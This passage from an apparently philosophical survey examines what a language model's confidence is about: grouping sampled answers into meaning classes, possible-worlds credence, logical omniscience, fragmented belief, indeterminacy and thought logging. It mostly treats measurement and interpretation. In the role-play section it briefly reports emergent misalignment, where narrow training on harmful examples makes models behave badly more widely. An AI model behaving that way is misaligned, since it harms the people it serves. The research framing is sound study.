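| "Mary Ann Evans" | Eliot; Evans and double answers; Brontë | 0.50 |
| "George Eliot (Mary Ann Evans)" | Eliot, Evans and double answers; Brontë | 0.80 |

The groups look consistent in all three cases because the procedure never makes the comparison that would expose the conflict. When the double answer comes first, for example, the program never compares "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans". Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order could affect their groups, but they report that most cases they inspected looked clear-cut. Dong and colleagues found that 97.0% of an entailment model's judgments of one-way entailment were transitive. Such conflicts are therefore probably uncommon for ordinary answers, though they should be more common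 where names, dates or quantities can be given with different degrees of precision.

Other ways of grouping don't depend on order, but they have drawbacks. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts two answers in the same group if any chain of matches connects them, because the judgments may not be transitive. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, also merges groups that share a link. This rule always gives 0.80 in the example. But a chain can also join answers that nobody would call the same, if "1871" matches "about 1871", which matches "the early 1870s", which matches "1873". *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any one member, then runs a second procedure to break up the larger groups. Any rule for breaking them up has to set how fine the groups should be, which the entailment test was meant to decide.

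Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand from each of two sets of questions. Their entailment model agreed with these labels in 92.7% of cases from one set and about 95% from the other. Agreement fell to 61% at a high sampling temperature, where many answers were nonsense.

McCabe and colleagues set a harder test, with 131 questions that have several right answers, such as a request to name a continent. One person sorted 100 answers to each question into classes of paraphrases. When the person found more than one class, an entailment model agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs, and a language model on about 84%. When the person put all 100 answers in one class, the language model still separated a fifth of the pairs. Because only one person sorted the answers, the test doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

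### Whose judgment of sameness counts

Even perfect agreement with people would not settle whether their judgment is the right standard for a model's confidence. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) survey the field and distinguish four places to look for a model's uncertainty: the separate parts of the network, its hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers), its token probabilities and the meanings of its answers. Only meanings require something from outside the model, a relation that determines which answers are the same. They add that the result is only as faithful as the tool that implements this relation.

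Suppose two models both give the *Middlemarch* answers in the original proportions, but only the first has learned that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. The second treats the names as belonging to two different possible authors. An evaluator who knows that they are the same person will report a confidence of 0.80 for both models. For the second model, this figure sums the support for two claims that the model treats as incompatible. That model might well answer no if asked whether Evans wrote the book.

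The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained has the same feature, because its training treats two answers as the same whenever the marker accepts both. If the marker accepts both names, the encoder learns to group them, whatever information the model under test has. Hoche and colleagues show that the encoder also groups answers that agree on a falsehood. It gave two ways of saying that Madrid is the capital of France a similarity of 0.98. So it has learned to do more than recognise correct answers, but its groupings still come from the marker's standard for agreement.

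Another option is to let the model sort its own answers. In their main experiment, Matta and colleagues used one model both to produce the answers and to judge which were equivalent. The sampling confidence was necessarily the same for every answer in a class. But the model's stated confidence and its yes-no probability could differ sharply between answers it had put in the same class. Either the wording adds noise to those two estimators, or the model's confidence does not follow the classes it produces when asked to sort answers.

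Some evidence suggests that uncertainty over meanings exists in the model and is not just a product of how evaluators group its answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether its semantic entropy on a question would be high or low. The classifiers succeeded even when given only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. This would be surprising if the model were uncertain only about wording.

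However, the classifiers predict how spread out the answers will be, not which answers belong to the same class. A hidden state that encoded only the question's difficulty could support the same prediction, since difficult questions should produce high entropy under almost any sensible way of sorting answers. The result is good evidence that models represent something like uncertainty about their answers, but it does not help decide whether "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are one answer or two for a given model.

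### The case for a task-relative relation

Defenders of the paraphrase view can reply that nobody needs a single correct relation of sameness. Kuhn and colleagues accept that theories of meaning are contested, but argue that researchers can set aside many of the difficulties when they have a specific model and use in mind. A reader who wants to know whether to trust an answer about *Middlemarch* can decide whether a pen name and a real name count as the same answer. She can test whether that choice serves her purpose by checking how well the resulting confidence predicts mistakes.

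Much current work works this way. *Intent Factored Generation* has a language model judge similarity using instructions the researchers write for each task. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75, a cut-off chosen with the help of native speakers. *HEDGE* automatically tunes its cut-off to maximize AUROC. These choices have large effects. When Hoche and colleagues raised their encoder's cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, which made the groups finer, the mean AUROC of one measure rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and was still rising at the last value they tried. They used 0.5 for their main results to avoid tuning the method on its own test.

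This is a good reply if the aim is to catch errors, but it changes what the number is about. If another task needs a different cut-off, the same model and the same 100 answers will yield a different confidence, and there is no more reason to call one figure the model's own than the other. Comparing AUROCs doesn't settle the matter, because AUROC measures how well a grouping predicts mistakes, and a grouping might predict them well by using facts that the model has never learned. "The model is 80% confident that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" then means that 80% of its answers match "George Eliot" by a standard that someone else chose.

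A relation tailored to the task also has trouble with answers that differ only in how specific they are. Dong and colleagues give the example of "in the 1920s", which implies "in the early 20th century" but is not implied by it. Semantic entropy therefore puts the two answers in different classes and counts the split between them as uncertainty, although both may be true. Their alternative keeps the classes but records which ones imply which, and counts the probability of a vaguer answer toward the more specific answers that imply it. On questions whose answers have this structure, it improved on the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 7.1%.

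As a measure of credence, however, this alternative wrongly counts vaguer answers toward more specific claims. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are "in the 1920s" and the other 70 are "in the early 20th century". The method credits all 100 to the 1920s. Only 30 of the answers commit the model to that decade, though all 100 imply the vaguer claim.

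## The view that confidence attaches to contents closed under entailment

A coarser view than paraphrase classes takes the object of confidence to be a way the world might be. Implications are then part of what a belief is about, so confidence in a specific claim carries over to every vaguer claim it implies. For example, confidence that an event happened "in the 1920s" carries over to the claim that it happened "in the early 20th century", an implication that paraphrase classes leave out.

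### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

The view goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962 and Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* of 1984. It represents a person's beliefs by a set $B$ of possible worlds, those that her beliefs do not rule out. A proposition $P$ is also a set of worlds, and she believes it if

$$B \subseteq P$$

that is, if *P* is true in every world she has left open. If $P$ entails $Q$, every world in $P$ is also in $Q$, so every world in $B$ is in $Q$ and she believes $Q$ as well. She needs no extra step of inference.

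Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, criticise this view but describe its attractions well. Someone who realises she left her keys on the table usually comes to believe at once that they are not in her pocket. A driver who swerves to avoid a moose believes it is larger than a golf ball, though he has surely never considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs of this kind to a map. Moving a mountain north on a map changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were.

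To turn beliefs into credences, the theory spreads a total probability of 1 over the worlds. The credence in a proposition is the combined probability of the worlds in which it is true. If *p* entails *q*, then

$$c(q) = c(p) + c(q \text{ and not } p) \geq c(p)$$

This view gives a better account of the 100 answers about dates. If frequencies measure credence, the model's credence in the early 20th century is 1.00. Its credence in the 1920s is somewhere from 0.30 to 1.00, because the 70 vaguer answers don't show how the model would divide their share among the decades. Someone would have to ask about the decade to narrow that range.

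### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences should obey the rules of probability because breaking those rules makes them less accurate. Hofweber and colleagues present his argument using the Brier score, which is the sum, over all the propositions, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better.

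Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. If *p* is true, its squared error is 0.3² + 0.6², or 0.45. If *p* is false, its squared error is 0.7² + 0.4², or 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce the error to 0.405 if *p* is true and 0.605 if it is false, so the model could become more accurate without learning anything about *p*. Coherent credences have no rival that is more accurate in every case, but Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is.

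The argument assumes that we measure inaccuracy by squaring the differences between credences and truth values. If we add up the differences without squaring them, both pairs of credences score 0.9 when *p* is true and 1.1 when it is false, so the coherent pair is no more accurate than the incoherent one. Squaring is a standard choice with a good defence, since it rewards honest forecasts, as the logarithmic penalty does.

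A second premise matters more for grain. Let *p* be the proposition that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and *q* the proposition that a woman wrote it. Credences of 0.8 in *p* and 0.6 in *q* violate the rule for entailment. The table compares these credences with a credence of 0.7 in each proposition.

| Situation | Score of 0.8 and 0.6 | Score of 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliot wrote it and was a woman | 0.20 | 0.18 |
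| Another woman wrote it | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A man other than Eliot wrote it | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Eliot wrote it and was a man | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in the first three situations and less accurate in the fourth. Given that Eliot was a woman, the fourth can't arise, so the coherent pair is more accurate in every remaining case. But a reader who takes "George" for a man's name has not excluded the fourth, so she can sensibly have a higher credence in *p* than in *q*. The accuracy argument requires coherence over a given set of possibilities. It doesn't determine which possibilities belong in the set, and that choice decides whether *p* entails *q*.

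### Whether coherence norms bind language models

Hofweber and colleagues use the accuracy argument to support their claim that coherence norms apply to models tuned for truthfulness. They generally exempt models that have only been pretrained, because the training text is full of contradictions, and a network that matches it well might give a credence above 0.5 to both a claim and its negation. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. Once training gives a model the aim of being truthful, incoherence becomes a defect, because other credences would be closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

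The claim about pretrained networks is plausible, with one qualification. Softmax ensures that a network's forecasts of text obey the rules of probability. Its pattern of assent to claims can still be incoherent, because pretraining encourages coherence there only where the training text is itself coherent.

The claim about tuned models depends on what their training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they believe to be true instead of what is true. Suppose the raters approve of *p* but, because they missed an implication, also approve of the denial of something *p* entails. The responses that earn the most reward are then inconsistent. Joyce's argument still shows that other credences would be more accurate, but the training no longer aims quite at accuracy. The norm therefore applies to a model only to the extent that its reward tracks truth.

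It is also hard to tell whether a model is failing to meet the norm. It might answer inconsistently because truthfulness training failed, or because it faithfully learned inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of inconsistency. They report a companion experiment of this kind in which a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. But a network that simply matched its text would show the same pattern, so the result seems at least as easy to explain without such norms.

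Even if a norm of equal credence in logically equivalent sentences clearly bound language models, it would not establish that their confidence attaches to sets of worlds. On the possible-worlds view, equivalent sentences share one content and so one credence, which means a model could not violate the norm. Violations are possible only if each sentence has its own credence, as it does under Hofweber and colleagues' formula. Such norms therefore fit better with fine-grained contents, which allow credences in equivalent sentences to differ, than with coarse ones. Defenders of coarse contents need another explanation of why a model, or a person, seems to accept a claim and reject its equivalent.

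### Logical omniscience

The main objection to the view is that it makes every believer *logically omniscient*. Kipper and colleagues imagine a man, Chip, who believes that the security code on his debit card is 107. Since 107 is prime in every possible world, his code is prime in every world where it is 107. The view therefore implies that Chip believes his code is prime, and that it is the 28th prime number. By the same reasoning, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem.

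Inconsistent beliefs are a worse problem for this view. *Belief or consequences* (Tancredi and Sharvit 2022) describes a pupil, Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. No possible world fits both answers, so the set of worlds that fits her beliefs is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so on this view Mary believes every proposition, and her mistake is indistinguishable from any other impossible belief.

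Logical omniscience also makes reasoning pointless. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. With a little effort, Watson can look at a note that gives the answer. If his credence in every logical truth is already 1, the note is useless to him and he shouldn't bother to look. A logically omniscient language model would likewise gain nothing from working through a mathematical problem before answering, yet developers train models to do so because it improves their answers.

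In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz warns against treating the objection as a plain observation. "Credence" is a theoretical term, and nobody has observed a person giving a necessary truth a credence below 1. We observe someone saying she doesn't know the twelfth digit of pi, or making a stupid move at chess. A defender of the view can try to explain such behaviour in other ways. Stalnaker suggested that a person who doubts a theorem may be ignorant about language. On his account, there is only one necessary truth, and she believes it but doesn't realise that this sentence expresses it.

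This explanation has a serious drawback when applied to a language model. If the model's yes-no probability for a theorem measures only its credence that a certain sentence is true, the same may hold for its yes-no probability for any other claim. Researchers would then have been measuring credences about sentences, which is close to what the string view holds.

### The preface paradox

The *preface paradox*, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, raises a different difficulty, about beliefs that fall short of certainty. An author may believe each claim in her book and still write in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but her claims together entail that the book contains no mistakes.

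Suppose a model gives an answer that makes ten independent claims, and its credence in each claim is 0.95. Its credence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. With twenty claims, it falls to about 0.36. If belief means a credence of at least 0.9, the model believes each claim but not their conjunction, even though its credences are coherent.

Closure under entailment is therefore a weaker constraint on credences than on Hintikka's beliefs. A consequence of a single claim must get at least as much credence as the claim itself. For a consequence of several claims together, the rules of probability guarantee only a credence of 1 minus the sum of the doubts about each claim. Ten doubts of 0.05 give a minimum of 0.50, and twenty give a minimum of 0. Because doubts can add up this way, a model's confidence in each sentence of a long answer doesn't by itself justify trusting the whole answer.

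Ordinary talk about belief doesn't always match these calculations. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, notes that it sounds odd to think that A will be at a party and that B will be there without thinking that both will. But it is fine to think of each of a million lottery tickets that it will lose without thinking that they all will. The view that belief is credence above a threshold explains the lottery case more easily than the party case. This contrast is one reason some philosophers hold that belief depends on more than credence.

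### Closure under obvious steps

The smallest repair would require credences to respect only obvious entailments. A competent believer shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, but she doesn't have to recognize every consequence of a set of axioms.

Elga and Rayo show that this compromise is unstable. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ be the lines of a long argument in which each line obviously entails the next. Respecting each step means that

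$$c(A_1) \leq c(A_2) \leq \dots \leq c(A_n)$$

and hence that $c(A_1) \leq c(A_n)$, however surprising the last line may be. Many proofs reach unobvious conclusions through obvious steps, so a credence function that respects all the steps has to respect the whole proof. We could allow confidence to drop by 0.01 at each step, but after a hundred steps this would permit any credence at all in the conclusion. The size of the permitted drop would also need some justification, and nothing in logic supplies one.

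### Fragmented belief

Elga and Rayo conclude that a single credence function is the wrong starting point. Following Stalnaker and David Lewis, they divide a believer's state of mind into fragments, each internally coherent. Their example is a crossword solver who has to find an English word ending in "MT". She can spell "dreamt" whenever she writes it, but the word doesn't come to mind now. They represent her by an *access table*, in which each row pairs a condition with a probability function. One such condition is working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind. She acts on the row for the condition she is in.

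Logical competence is then a property of the whole table. In any condition, a competent believer has access to the obvious logical facts about the sentences she is attending to, but other logical facts may be available only in other rows, so reasoning can help her. When Moriarty offers Watson £100 against £5 on a complicated sentence, Watson at first gives it a fair chance of being true. He then considers the sentence part by part, and each step adds logical information to every row of his table. By the end, the sentence has probability 0 in every row, because it is a contradiction, and he declines the bet.

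This model fits some features of language models, since a prompt is a natural candidate for a condition and each line of reasoning a language model writes changes the condition for the next. But "the language model's credence in *p*" then no longer refers to a single number. If high probability in any one row were enough for confidence, the crossword solver would be confident both that "dreamt" ends in "MT" and that it doesn't, but if confidence required high probability in every row, she wouldn't be confident of a spelling she knows well. Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing whatever set of beliefs best predicts how the person would behave across conditions. Smolin and Wilder similarly inferred one number from many prompts.

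Another problem is how finely to divide the conditions. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture the believer's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically. If every prompt had its own row, the table would merely list a model's responses, and the model's credence could change when a question was reworded without any incoherence. The view would then differ little in practice from the string view. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects more generally that fragmentation makes beliefs too erratic to explain action. We say that Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy. If that belief guided her only under certain conditions, we would expect her to eat beans only when those conditions held.

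### Belief relative to a question

Hoek, building on work by Seth Yalcin and others, instead treats each belief as an answer to a particular question. The question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer, and the belief is made up of one or more of these cells. The belief guides action when the believer faces that question.

In Hoek's example, Juliet finds a note with a smudged phone number ending in 6300. She recognises it as Romeo's and hurries to his house. Nobody is in, so she goes to a phone booth to call him, but she can't remember the last four digits. She can answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", although the same fact settles both. Her abilities don't change during the story, so the account is better at predicting when she will act on her information than one that posits an unexplained shift between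 fragments.

Sampling confidence already depends on a question in this way, since a collapsing function sorts answers relative to the question asked. This dependence may also explain some apparent contradictions in models. Mandelkern considers a lottery in which Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets and 550 other people have one each. People say no when asked whether Susie will win, but name Susie when asked who will win. Holguín explains such judgments by treating a thought as a guess at the answer to the question being asked, and a guess can be rational even when credence in it is low. A model that named Susie as the winner and then said "no" when asked whether this answer was correct would look inconsistent, but a credence of 0.45 in her winning accounts for both replies.

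However, making belief relative to a question doesn't remove logical omniscience. Kipper and colleagues point out that "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?" Relative to that question, Chip can't believe that his code is 107 without also believing that it is prime. And if he has any belief at all relative to the question "Is 107 prime?", he must believe that it is. Kipper (2024) raises a similar objection to Hoek's version in *Idle Questions*, and Teague argues in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes* that the problem also arises for other attitudes, such as wondering.

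The account leaves out the difficulty of computing an answer, which chess illustrates. Describing a position takes about 133 bits of information, while saying whether it contains a forced checkmate takes only one. Yet a player can see the position at a glance and may never work out whether there is a forced checkmate, because the difficulty comes from the computation required rather than from how finely the question divides the possibilities.

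Kipper and colleagues therefore make belief depend on the procedures a believer can run in the time available. Most people who know that 294 is divisible by 6 also know that it is divisible by 2, because they check for divisibility by 2 on the way. Someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might not know this. The account sounds right for language models, which could also reach the same answer by calculating or recalling it. But it no longer guarantees in general that belief extends to consequences. Whether a model that believes *p* also believes *q* would depend on how it arrives at *p*, which we can't tell from its answer to a question about *p*.

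### Awareness and impossible worlds

Two other repairs add something to the possible-worlds picture instead of dividing it up. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished implicit belief, which is closed under entailment, from explicit belief, which also requires awareness. Stalnaker's absent-minded detective illustrates the distinction. He believes that the butler did it and has never thought of the chauffeur. His belief implies that the chauffeur is innocent, but he doesn't explicitly believe this, and he might well change his mind about the butler if he considered the chauffeur.

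Lack of awareness can explain why someone fails to consider a claim, but it is less able to explain why someone who is considering a claim fails to work out whether it is true. Chip may know what a prime number is and wonder whether 107 is prime, yet not work out the answer. A model asked about a claim is in the same position, because the prompt already contains the claim. A theorist could stipulate that the model isn't "aware" of any claim whose truth it fails to work out, but this would only label the failure without explaining it.

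Impossible worlds give a more flexible repair. They are descriptions of how things could not be, such as one on which 107 is not prime. If Chip's beliefs leave such a world open, he can believe that his code is 107 without believing that it is prime. Impossible worlds also let Mary's inconsistent answers have a content without committing her to believing everything.

It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If we admit a world for every assignment of truth and falsity to sentences, even "sunny and windy" and "windy and sunny" can have different credences, and confidence is no longer closed under any entailment. Elga and Rayo show the practical problem with a closely related proposal, which defines credences over such assignments. Suppose a pianist can press a key with her left ring finger. Someone might describe this option as using the second finger from the left or the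 fourth from the right, and the two descriptions might have different expected values. A theory of choice then needs a rule for which description to use. If we instead exclude the assignments that break obvious rules, the chain argument against closure under obvious steps may force us to exclude the remaining impossible worlds as well.

### Consequences in belief reports

Beliefs may seem closed under entailment partly because of how people report them. Tancredi and Sharvit argue that "Mary believes that *p*" can be true merely because *p* can be inferred from what she believes. The inference may also use premises that the person judging the report believes and Mary doesn't.

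Mary wrote that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4. Her teacher knows that 1 + 4 = 5, so he can truly report that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5. He can also report that she believes that 2 + 2 = 7, since this follows from her two answers. But if Mary has never heard of imaginary numbers, he can't truly report that she has beliefs about them. Tancredi and Sharvit get this result by allowing only inferences that start from particular beliefs and proceed by formal steps, whereas Hintikka's account counts her as believing everything that her beliefs as a whole entail.

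Under this proposal, a researcher who gets the answer "George Eliot" from a language model can report that the model believes a woman wrote *Middlemarch*, although the researcher has supplied the premise that Eliot was a woman. An evaluator who counts every answer naming a woman and reports a confidence of 1.00 relies on the same kind of premise. Both reports may be acceptable English even if the model has never connected the name with a woman, but in that case neither is a good guide to how the model will answer when asked whether a man or a woman wrote the book.

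## The view that no fixed proposition is the object of confidence

A language model's confidence might be about a string, a paraphrase class or a set of possible worlds, but perhaps none of these answers is right in every case. Three easily confused positions lead towards that conclusion. Suppose a model normally says that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* but says, while playing a Victorian gossip, that a country clergyman did. According to *measurement scepticism*, the model may have a definite credence about the author, but its answers may be a poor guide to that credence. According to *relativity*, the model has one credence in ordinary conversation and another while playing the gossip, and neither is more truly its own. According to *indeterminacy*, even someone who knew everything about the model could describe its beliefs in several incompatible ways, and no fact would make one description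 correct. Measurement scepticism is the mildest of the three. It denies only that we know which credences a model has, so it is compatible with every view described so far.

### Measurement scepticism

Keeling and Street think it quite possible that models have credences but that researchers' claims about them are generally false, because no known mechanism makes the standard measures track credences. For instance, a model's stated confidence is only one of several numbers it could have written.

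Collecting many answers reduces this problem but makes the result depend on settings the user controls, such as temperature and the cut-off in top-p sampling. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. Suppose again that each of the four *Middlemarch* answers were a single token. A cut-off of 0.8 would exclude "It was George Eliot" and lower the share of answers naming the right woman from 0.80 to 0.76. A cut-off of 0.4 would leave only "George Eliot", so the model would look certain.

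When confidence is measured by the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no", it isn't clear how to count replies such as "probably". That word itself expresses a degree of confidence, and if the model gives it a probability of 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine that degree with the 0.12.

Looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. A truth probe can often predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true, so those states carry information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that the states could carry this information without being beliefs. If a model had desires whose strength correlated with truth, a probe could succeed by detecting those desires. Even a state that resembled belief might not come in degrees.

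Keeling and Street ask for a mechanism, which is a demanding standard. People trusted thermometers long before they understood heat, because different thermometers agreed with one another and predicted when water would freeze. Smolin and Wilder later provided similar evidence by inferring a single number from many kinds of response. This evidence makes scepticism about the most capable models harder to defend, although it leaves open which proposition the number measures confidence in.

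Millière and Buckner (2026) overstate the sceptical case in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They say Keeling and Street argue that all three major methods are unreliable, and they call the problem of getting from tokens to propositions "intractable". But Keeling and Street allow that sampling might work with the right settings, and say only that the step from tokens to propositions is unclear.

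### Beliefs relative to a character

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a role changes anything besides what a model says. They gave models 15 personas from the past, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they assembled 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false ones on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

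They created the personas in four ways. Two used only the prompt, which either described the character or supplied biographical questions and answers. The other two were fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers and a longer "character training" based on a description of the character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they tested models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely.

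A truth probe then scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In a separate test, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether the model stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on that claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models.

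| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, and its probe score covers only those about historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough.

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time. But when challenged, they usually abandoned the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character. They maintained 64.9% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted, so pressure alone doesn't explain the reversals. The two prompting methods likewise changed what the models said but barely changed the probe scores.

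These results count against the simplest kind of relativity, in which a new role brings a new set of beliefs. Character training and emergent misalignment produced the largest shifts, but they alter the model's weights, so they seem to show that training can change a model's beliefs, not that those beliefs depend on context. Prompting is the fairer test because it leaves the weights alone, and it mostly changed what the model said.

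This argument depends on how well the probe measures belief. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it may instead respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and they use the word "belief" only as a convenient shorthand. Their figures give some reason for concern. After fine-tuning, the false statements that the characters would have accepted had an average score of 0.43. Training had raised the score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before any role-play, although statements that the model simply took to be false should have scored near 0. If the probe partly measures plausibility, a role could change a model's beliefs without changing the score much.

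The probe scores are somewhat related to behaviour. The models stood by about 7% of statements with a fairly low score (one standard deviation below the mean) and 27% of those with a fairly high one. Plausibility might explain this too, since plausible claims are easier to defend. But behaviour was also related to how far training had moved each score, which plausibility alone wouldn't explain.

### Indeterminacy

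Someone who accepts indeterminacy would not expect a better probe to settle which proposition a model's confidence attaches to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Translating the word as "rabbit" fits everything the speaker does, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Quine thought more evidence would not help the translator choose, because there is no fact about which translation is right.

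Donald Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs, using the speaker's behaviour as evidence. In 1974, David Lewis supposed that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how, and how far, those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means.

The difficulty is partly that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. Suppose a model can answer a question or decline, and that it values a right answer at 1, a wrong answer at $-L$ and declining at 0. Answering is worthwhile if its credence $c$ in the answer satisfies

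$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the model answers, an interpreter who thinks it minds a mistake three times as much as it values a success ($L = 3$) will conclude that its credence is above 0.75. An interpreter who sets $L$ at 1 will conclude only that it is above 0.5. A credence of 0.6 is therefore compatible with the second interpretation but not the first.

More choices at different stakes would help. Keeling and Street describe Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented by only one credence function. But like Joyce's accuracy argument, the theorem takes the set of possibilities as given, so it can't determine how finely to divide them. If the set treats "Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "Evans wrote *Middlemarch*" as distinct, the method can produce two credences. Otherwise, it produces one.

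If a model bets differently on the two names, an interpreter who treats them as one possibility has some reason to reconsider. That interpreter could still keep the simpler description and count some of the bets as errors. Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this kind of trade-off is legitimate. One observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and both can make money by betting on what comes next. On this account, the choice between coarse and fine propositions may depend on how much error an interpreter will tolerate in exchange for a shorter description.

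Davidson thought indeterminacy was harmless because two schemes of interpretation are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the analogy fails because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. In his example, two people interpreting a woman called Ella agree about most of her beliefs, but one predicts that she will kill herself and the other doesn't. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a pattern in the mistakes that would help him improve his scheme. If their records are equally good over the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact would make one of them right about what Ella really believes.

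Dennett shows at most that two accounts of a system's beliefs could disagree in important cases and still predict its behaviour equally well. Nobody seems to have found such a pair for a language model. Some philosophers also doubt that such pairs would remain under a fuller set of rules for interpretation. McCarthy finds that the constraints suggested by Davidson and Lewis allow many incompatible accounts of even a simple language, but argues that a fairly modest set of further principles could resolve the indeterminacies that naturally arise.

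On a more radical view, a language model's outputs have no literal meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker meant. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) generalises from such cases, arguing that literal meaning always requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them. If so, a sampled answer expresses no proposition for the model to be confident in. But a model that goes on to explain how to free the animal without hurting it has distinguished the two readings in every way that matters for prediction. Part of the dispute is whether this amounts to an intention. The argument also concerns what outputs mean, and a model could have an internal state with a definite content even if its sentences had none.

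### Thought logging

In practice, interpreters of AI systems have an advantage over Quine's translator because they can inspect nearly every computation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using these computations, together with relevant facts about a system's environment, to work out its *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs, desires and credences. His central challenge is *thought logging*, building a second system that lists these attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a particular queen move will win.

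Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Many identify concepts instead of propositions, and a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Standard probes for whole propositions need separate training for each one, so they can't discover a belief nobody thought to look for.

The log might also never end. Chalmers notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. For example, a model that believes Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* would also believe that Eliot wrote it or Paris is in Peru. He suggests recording only the judgments active at a given time, recording only the most significant attitudes, or having the log answer queries instead of listing everything.

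How serious this problem is depends on how finely we distinguish beliefs. On the string view, there is no reason to add "*p* or *q*" to the list unless the model has a separate attitude to that sentence. On the possible-worlds view, every such belief belongs on the list, but the list is unnecessary because a single assignment of probabilities to worlds fixes the credence in *p* and in everything that follows from it.

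Chalmers allows for records of this kind by introducing *generalised propositional attitudes*, whose objects need not have the structure of sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate although it contains nothing like a sentence, and its content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure. Some contents may be impossible to express in our language or the system's, and a log would need new notation for them. A model could then have a definite state of confidence even though no English sentence correctly completed "The model is 80% confident that ...". The notion also covers thermostats, so researchers can use it without settling whether AI systems have minds. Millière and Buckner describe the programme as a middle path between denying that models have attitudes and crediting them with human ones.

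This flexibility lets whoever designs the log choose how finely to distinguish propositions. Chalmers offers some guidance in discussing *narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states. A log of narrow content might use "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". By the same standard, the log should have two entries for the author of *Middlemarch* if the model has never connected George Eliot with Mary Ann Evans, but might need only one if it has.

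### How much instability is too much

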